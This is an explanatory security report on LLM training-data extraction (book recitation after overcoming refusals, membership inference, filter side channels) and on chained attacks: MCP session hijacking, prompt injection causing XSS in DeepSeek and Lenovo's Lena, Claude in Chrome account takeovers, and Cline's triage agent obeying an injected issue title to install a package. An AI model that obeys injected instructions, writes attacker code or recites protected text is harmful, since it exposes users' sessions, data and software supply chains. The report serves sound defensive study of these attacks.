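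For each book, the researchers took a short opening passage, usually the first sentence or two. They gave the model the beginning of the passage, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and compared its reply with the rest of the passage. If a single unbroken stretch of the reply matched at least 60% of the missing text, they asked the model to go on, repeating that request up to hundreds of times without supplying any more of the book. They normally stopped when the model refused or announced the end of the book, or when they reached a limit on requests.

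Gemini and Grok complied from the start. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, and the researchers needed 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1 to overcome the refusals and begin extracting *Harry Potter*.

### Counting only long matches

A model can write a scene that follows a novel's plot without copying its text, and a few words will still match the book by chance. GPT-4.1 did this with *A Game of Thrones*, keeping the characters and events but not the sentences. The researchers' score, near-verbatim recall, excludes such text. They compute it in three steps.

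1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the model's text and come in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard every piece shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining pieces if no more than ten words separate them, then discard everything shorter than 100 words.

If the method counts $m$ matching words from a book of $|B|$ words, the recall is $m/|B|$. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, small formatting differences split 150 words into six runs. The method rejoined the runs and counted the 141 words that matched exactly. If one run had been a little shorter, none of the passage would have been counted, so recall tends to understate how much the model reproduced.

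As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue its opening, so the researchers did not compute a recall score for it. The control therefore tests the first step but not the score, though a 100-word match is very unlikely to occur by chance.

### Results and cost

The table shows one run per model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

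| Model | Refusals to overcome first | Requests to continue | Recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly lower recall for the same runs: 92.3%, 3.9%, 74.0% and 69.0%. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

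Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and 70% of *The Hobbit*, but only 0.8% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 0.1% of *Catch-22*. Most of the other runs recovered less than 10% of a book. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% of *Harry Potter*, but that came to about 3,200 words.

Claude's run was expensive because each request included the conversation so far. Claude generated about 118,000 tokens, but the repeated input added up to 29 million.

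These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers chose different settings for each one, looking for those that produced the most text, and usually report the best single run. GPT-4.1's recall is low because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more, so the model had memorised text that the main test didn't extract.

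Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the method still worked on some of the systems. The study does not cover the models that have since replaced them.

The results matter more for copyright lawsuits than for piracy because, as the researchers acknowledge, people can already pirate *Harry Potter* without a language model. In two US cases decided in 2025, the judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court ruled in November 2025 that both the reproduced text and the copy inside the model can infringe copyright, and OpenAI has appealed.

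### What counts as memorised

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights store that text in some form. Extraction occurs when the model produces the text in its output, so a model can memorise a passage that nobody manages to extract.

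The usual test takes 100 tokens of text from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words, long enough that an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The tester must already have the text, and the test works poorly on chatbots, which tend to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it.

Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so one failed attempt is only weak evidence that a model can't reproduce a passage. The probability of producing a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it produces 50 of them in a row with probability $0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$. At 0.9 per token, the probability falls to about 0.005.

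Repeated attempts help here as they do in prompt injection. If the model produces a passage with probability $p$ in one attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is again $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ and $n=100$, this is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the same relation solved for $n$. To reach a 95% chance at $p=0.01$, an attacker needs

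$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-0.95)}{\log(1-0.01)}\approx 298.1,$$

or 299 attempts.

With enough attempts, a model would produce even text it had never seen, so a tester needs to know how probable a passage would be without memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by running the same test on text written after the model's training. They used Wikipedia articles and OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages from later articles. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Studies that count matches as short as ten tokens without such a comparison can therefore overstate memorisation considerably.

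They then compared four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the later book, excluding quotations from older works. The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. These values are small because each is the product of 50 token probabilities; $10^{-21}$ is an average of about 0.38 per token.

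By this standard, Llama had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last almost seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and would appear within a realistic number of attempts. The model showed effectively no memorisation of *Killer Instinct*, one of the four books, although it had trained on it.

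### Why repetition and size matter

Each time a passage occurs in the training data, the model becomes a little more likely to produce its exact words. These small gains per token compound over a long passage. Raising the average probability per token from 0.9 to 0.99 makes 50 correct tokens in a row more than a hundred times as likely.

A small model has to use its weights mainly for patterns that help with many texts, while a larger one has more room for the exact wording of a single text, even if that wording is useless elsewhere. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises earlier measurements that fit this explanation, in which memorisation rises with model size, prompt length and the number of times a text is repeated in the training data.

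Text can also be extracted if it occurs only once in the training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 1,000 passages that each appear once in its training data. Given 50 tokens of a passage, their best method recovered the next 50 exactly about half of the time. The passages come from a benchmark made for extraction research, so this rate is not typical. But text that occurs only once matters most for privacy, because a person's phone number may appear in only one document.

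### Recovering text the attacker doesn't have

Ahmed and colleagues knew which books they wanted and had copies to compare with the output. Someone looking for a stranger's phone number has neither, and has to work out whether the number came from the training data or is made up.

In the best-known extraction of this kind, in 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found prompts that made ChatGPT abandon its usual answers and output training text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the prompts were unrelated to the text they produced, and the longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters. OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr's team searched for the output in a large collection of text that was probably similar. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens matched exactly. Such matches are strong evidence, but the team could confirm only text that was also in their collection.

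*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) presents a more systematic way to do this with open models. A model's next-token predictions are usually very uncertain just before it starts reciting, so the researchers designed prompts to produce that uncertainty. Without using any training text, they reached an extraction rate of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B. On a chat version of Llama 3 70B, they reached 18.8% after further training had weakened its usual behaviour, compared with 2.8% for an earlier method. The attacker needs the model's weights to design the prompts, which an API customer doesn't have. The recovered text may also be harmless. One example in the paper is the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd".

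Recent commercial models still recite some of their training data. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, after finding that leading models reproduced its official solutions almost word for word.

### Why membership inference is weaker evidence

An attacker who already has a text can use membership inference to try to tell whether it was in the training data. Most methods score the text by the probability the model assigns to it, sometimes compared with how ordinary the text is. The result is a statistical judgement, whereas extraction produces the text itself.

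That judgement is often poor. Al Sahili and colleagues cite a benchmark on which existing methods did little better than guessing. Critics replied that it made the task unusually hard by choosing very similar members and non-members. Other benchmarks made the task too easy by using older texts as members and newer ones as non-members, so a simple program could separate the two by their vocabulary without consulting the model.

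False alarms are a particular problem because most texts an attacker might test were not in the training data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 candidate texts were in it, and that a test detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The test then flags 80 texts that were in the training data and 495 that were not, so about six out of seven positive results are wrong.

Membership inference also adds little to extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues had GPT-Neo generate 20 continuations for each passage and used various inference methods to pick the right one. The best methods were only slightly better than choosing the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability.

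### A disputed figure of 90%

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that they had recovered up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They fine-tuned the models to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, with unbroken passages of over 460 words.

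Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine extraction but rejects the percentage. Liu and colleagues counted every match of at least five words and combined the matches from 100 answers per excerpt. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording, so a good model can reconstruct a short phrase it hasn't memorized. Cooper would have run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. In a related test, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on synthetic stories alone.

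Cooper also objected that the paper did not break the matches down by length. A version of the paper with that breakdown supports much of the criticism. In the tests across authors, matches of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the recovered text, and passages of 50 words or more only 5.6%. Since the average score was 48.5%, the long passages come to roughly 3% of a book. This version also includes checks against unrelated books, which test whether the matches could be coincidence but not whether they came from hints in the summaries. In a few cases the share was far above average, and passages of 50 words or more covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's answers.

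Cooper also co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which uses a competing measure. But readers can use the breakdown by length to check the main objection without relying on Cooper's judgement.

### Text in the weights and text in the context

A chatbot can also reveal text that is not in its weights. For example, it can reveal the developer's system prompt, which is part of its context, if a user gets it to repeat the prompt. Zhou and colleagues list system prompts separately from training data, as property of the developer who wrote them.

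Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others. It repeated both groups equally well because each passage was in the prompt, so repeating a passage was not evidence that the model had memorized it. Similarly, a chatbot that quotes a news article after searching the web may be copying it from the search results.

A developer can replace a leaked system prompt within minutes and can keep passwords out of it in the first place, but a provider cannot delete a book from a trained model as easily. PromptPeek recovers another kind of text, a different customer's live prompt, from the serving engine's cache rather than from the model's answers.

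### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Refusals do not remove memorised text from a model. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B and found that the original readily reproduced text from books, while the version trained as an assistant hardly did. Fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami's novels brought most of this behaviour back. To reduce memorisation itself, a developer has to change the training data or the way the model is trained.

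Removing duplicates from the training data is the easier option. It takes away the repetition that makes a passage easy to memorise, and developers do it anyway to improve their models. But a search for exact copies misses quotations and slightly different editions of a popular book, and text that occurs only once stays in the data.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. The developer limits how much each training example can change the weights and adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any two sets of training data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

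$$P[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in S]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure. If $\varepsilon$ is small, $A$ is almost as likely to produce the resulting model with the record as without it, so the model can reveal little about that record. The guarantee protects a phone number in a single document better than a famous novel, which may be spread over thousands of records. The noise also tends to make the model less accurate.

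Removing near-duplicates from the training data can undo the privacy guarantee of differentially private training. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who can add documents to the training data. The attacker writes several that resemble a target record but not one another. If the target is in the data, the filter for near-duplicates removes the attacker's documents, and if it isn't, they stay. The attacker then tests whether the model has learned them to find out whether the target was in the data.

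One person's record now changes several others, but the guarantee covers a change to only one record. If ten records change, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{10\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon=1$, that is about 22,000 instead of 2.7. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated the attack mainly on image classifiers, but the reasoning also applies to text.

### Filters and monitoring that reveal data

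An output filter compares each answer with protected text and blocks close matches. A provider can add one without retraining the model. Gemini's filter sometimes returned an empty reply to Ahmed and colleagues, but they still recovered about three quarters of *Harry Potter* from the model. A filter that looks for exact matches also misses text with small changes.

A filter that checks answers against the whole training set can reveal what that set contains. An attacker asks the model to repeat a text, and if the filter blocks the answer, the text was in the training data. This is membership inference with almost no errors, and it works even if the model has memorised nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues used the filter in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, to find the exact date its training data ended.

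They also combined such a filter with a public language model and recovered private cryptographic keys from the model's training data. An attacker who knows how a secret begins can check guesses at the rest by observing whether the filter blocks them, much as PromptPeek uses cache hits. A provider can prevent most of this leakage by filtering only against well-known published works. A blocked answer then reveals little, but the filter no longer protects private records.

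Query monitoring flags suspicious requests rather than answers. A provider can easily notice a customer who asks 480 times for the next part of the same novel, but an author working on a manuscript may also ask a model to continue a text many times. An attacker can spread the requests over several accounts, as the distillers did, so a provider may want to compare requests from different customers.

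That comparison can leak information about customers' queries. If a filter rejects a request because it resembles another customer's, the sender learns that someone has asked something similar. Debenedetti and colleagues show that an attacker can use this to check whether other customers have sent particular queries. A provider can prevent the leak by monitoring each account separately, but will then miss an attacker who uses many accounts.

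## Attacks that lead from one family to another

A filter that protects one part of a service can leak information from another, because the parts affect each other. Attackers can exploit these connections deliberately, using a weakness in how a server handles sessions to feed false text to a model, or injecting text into a model to steal a login.

### False answers in another user's session: oatpp-mcp

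In October 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6515, a flaw in oatpp-mcp. Programs built with the Oat++ web framework use oatpp-mcp to supply tools to AI applications through MCP, the standard for such connections.

JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes how the AI application keeps a connection to the server open and the server assigns that connection a session identifier. The application includes the identifier in every later request, and the server sends the answer through the matching connection. The identifier therefore determines who receives the answer, regardless of who sent the request.

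oatpp-mcp used the session's address in the server's memory as the identifier. Programs reuse memory, so a new session can get the address of one that has ended.

1. The attacker opens and closes many sessions and records their identifiers.
2. A victim's application connects and gets one of these identifiers.
3. The attacker sends requests with that identifier.
4. The server processes them and sends the answers to the victim.

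JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude application and a test server that recommended Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, the attacker's requests made the server recommend a malicious one. Claude showed the user this answer and discarded the real one. Most applications accept an answer only if its number matches a request they have sent, but they number their requests in sequence, so an attacker can try low numbers until one matches.

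The attacker needs network access to the server, and the server must use the older of MCP's two web connections. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 6.8 out of 10 and offers no workaround. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-42788* (2025) lists no fixed version.

### Why random identifiers help and training does not

JFrog recommends random identifiers of at least 128 bits. If $N$ sessions are open and an attacker tries $r$ identifiers per second, the average time to hit one of them is about

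$$\frac{2^{128}}{N\,r}\ \text{seconds}$$

An attacker making a billion guesses per second against a million open sessions would need about $10^{16}$ years to find a valid session identifier. A list of old identifiers would be useless, because the server would practically never issue the same one twice.

Training the model cannot replace this fix. The false answer is the name of a package, with no suspicious instruction for the model to ignore, and it comes from the server the user chose. The model receives the same text whether the server is answering the user or the attacker. As with the forged refund approvals, it therefore cannot reject every false answer without also rejecting genuine ones.

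A random identifier protects a session only while it stays secret. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026), published in July, covers a flaw in MCP's official Python library, which already used random identifiers. The library did not check whether a request came from the user who had opened the session. Anyone who found an identifier in a log could use it, even while logged in as a different user. With the newer type of connection, the server sent the answers to the intruder, who could read data as well as inject it.

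Version 1.27.2 ties each session to the user who opened it. However, if a gateway sends many users' requests under one login, those users can still enter each other's sessions unless the server has a way to distinguish them. API relays cause the same problem for prompt caches. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) records no exploitation of the session flaw.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions from the standard on 28 July, though older servers will remain in use for some time. A server that needs to remember something between requests can now give the model a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that predictable handles would let attackers take over other users' work again. The handle is also in the model's context, so injected text might get the model to reveal it. The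 server should therefore check that each handle belongs to the logged-in user, much as the protocol's *Security Best Practices* already recommends for session identifiers.

### Injected text that steals a login: DeepSeek

In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack in the opposite direction, from injection to session theft. His account, Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, describes a text file that a user uploads to DeepSeek's chatbot for analysis. Instructions in the file made the model include web code in its answer. The chat page treated the code as part of the page instead of displaying it as text, so the browser ran it.

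This is cross-site scripting, an old type of web flaw in which an outsider's code runs with the page's own rights. The code could read the login credential that DeepSeek kept in the browser's storage, which was all a thief needed to take over the session. Rehberger's demonstration displayed the credential on screen but did not send it anywhere. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging messages with Rehberger.

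The best way to stop this attack is to have the page display all of the model's output as text. Injected instructions can then still spoil an answer, but they cannot run code. A strict content security policy can block code that gets through. DeepSeek could also have kept the credential in a cookie that scripts can't read. That prevents copying, but a script in the page could still send requests as the user.

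### Lenovo's chatbot and an administrator's session

Researchers found a similar flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer-support chatbot, in 2025. According to Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), a single 400-character message made Lena write code into its answer, which the server saved with the conversation. If the attacker then asked for a human and a support employee opened the conversation, the code would run in the employee's browser and send the session cookie to the attacker, who might then read other customers' chats. Lenovo fixed the flaw, but CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* notes that it is unclear whether criminals had used it before.

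In June 2026 the security company Quarkslab described a longer chain, which its testers had used on a customer's live system with permission. They got the model to put code into their own conversation, where it could harm only them. But the server, like Meta AI's, didn't check whether a conversation belonged to the user opening it, so any logged-in user who had the address could see it. The testers could therefore send the address to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, the code copied the session cookie, which the system had left readable to scripts, and the testers gained control of the whole platform.

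Displaying the answer as text would have stopped this attack at the start. An ownership check would have kept the code in the testers' own conversation, and a protected cookie would have kept them from copying the administrator's session. Quarkslab prioritizes the first fix and recommends treating the model's output as untrusted.

An attacker who injects instructions into a browser agent can use the victim's sessions without copying a credential. In Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, an email with injected instructions steered Anthropic's browser agent, which acts in accounts where the user is already logged in, and the researchers took over accounts on Slack, X and Claude. Device-bound credentials would not stop the agent's requests, because the agent sends them from the user's own browser and device. Users can limit the damage by running the agent in a separate browser profile that isn't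 logged in to sensitive accounts.

### A bug report that led to an unauthorised release: Cline

Researchers demonstrated all the attacks above. In early 2026, somebody used a chain of this kind against Cline, an open-source coding assistant.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent based on Claude to sort the bug reports, called issues, that people file on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no response and disclosed it in *Clinejection* on 9 February.

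By then someone else had already used it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title told the agent to install a package. The person who posted the issue had apparently found Khan's tests in a public copy of the project. Code from the package put altered files into Cline's build cache, which stores software components between builds and is unrelated to a KV cache. The nightly release job loaded these files, which stole its publishing credentials.

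| Step | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's title enters the agent's prompt | Letting only trusted contributors start the agent |
| The agent installs the package | Giving the agent no tool for running commands |
| The release job loads altered files | Building releases without the shared cache |
| The nightly job's credentials also work for the main product | Separate publishing accounts for nightly and main releases |
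| The stolen credential keeps working | Revoking it and checking that the revocation worked |

Cline removed the agent about half an hour after Khan's disclosure and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of software packages. It then told Khan that all the old credentials were invalid. On 17 February somebody used the old npm credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Testing it after the replacement would have revealed the mistake. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), Cline has since changed how it publishes to npm, so that its release process proves its identity each time instead of relying on a stored credential.

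The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which may include repeated and automated downloads. Bargury thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, since OpenClaw is not malware and the rest of the tool was unchanged. Cline found no evidence that the release exposed user data, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. But an attacker could have used the same credential to distribute an infostealer, and one injected issue title might then have led to thousands of stolen sessions.

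### What infostealers get from an AI agent's files: OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and keeps its settings, keys and notes there. In the same month, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had copied these files from a victim's computer. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which was later among the infostealers used to steal the Claude sessions. The malware collected the files in a general search for sensitive data and had no component written for OpenClaw.

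A stolen chatbot session gives a thief access to the user's chats and connected accounts until the provider ends the session. Stolen OpenClaw files could give a thief access to an agent on the victim's own computer. One of the files contained the credential for OpenClaw's gateway, the program through which other software reaches the agent. If the gateway accepts outside connections, a thief could use that credential to connect to the agent from elsewhere. The owner can prevent this by keeping the gateway closed to the internet, and can also replace the credential.

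Another file contained the private key that identifies the victim's device. A thief who has this key can sign messages as that device and may pass checks meant to keep out unknown devices. Malware could copy the key along with the credential because OpenClaw stored it in an ordinary file. Storing the key in the computer's security chip, as device-bound browser sessions do, would have prevented the copying.

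The infostealer also took the agent's instructions and memory. Hudson Rock expects the memory files to contain records of the owner's daily activities, private messages and appointments. The owner can replace a key but cannot make this information secret again. An attacker could use it to write more convincing injections, such as an email that appears to continue a real conversation with a colleague.

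The files were stolen, but Hudson Rock does not report that anyone used them. Its warning that they could lead to a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity comes from its own AI system's analysis of what an attacker could do with them.

### Four attacks on one application

Zhou and colleagues describe an application that looks up web pages and sends its requests to a commercial model through an intermediary. Instructions on an attacker's page enter the context and make the application's agent send that context to the attacker's server. Another tenant recovers the application's system prompt by timing the shared cache. The intermediary can also switch to a cheaper model and bill for more tokens than the model processed. The example is hypothetical, but researchers have studied each type of attack separately.

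Only the first two steps form a chain, because the tenant and the intermediary can attack even if the injection fails. If four independent steps each have a 10% chance of success, a chain that needs all of them succeeds 0.01% of the time, whereas at least one of four separate attacks succeeds 34% of the time. Testing each defence alone would not reveal this difference, since each test would give 10% in both cases.

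Real defences are often not independent. Cline had separate credentials for its nightly and main releases, but either credential could publish the main product. One defence can also undermine another, as when removing near-duplicates weakens differential privacy.

Separate tests for each family can miss an attack that chains them. A prompt injection test that checks only for harmful tool calls would have missed DeepSeek's flaw, because the attack only needed the model to write an answer. A web test that checks only the text users type would also have missed it, because the model wrote the code.

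None of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues examined tests how defences in different layers of a service work together. They suggest, for example, testing a serving engine that runs on confidential-computing hardware but still shares prefixes between tenants. The hardware might pass every test of its protection against the machine's owner while another tenant recovers prompts from the response times.
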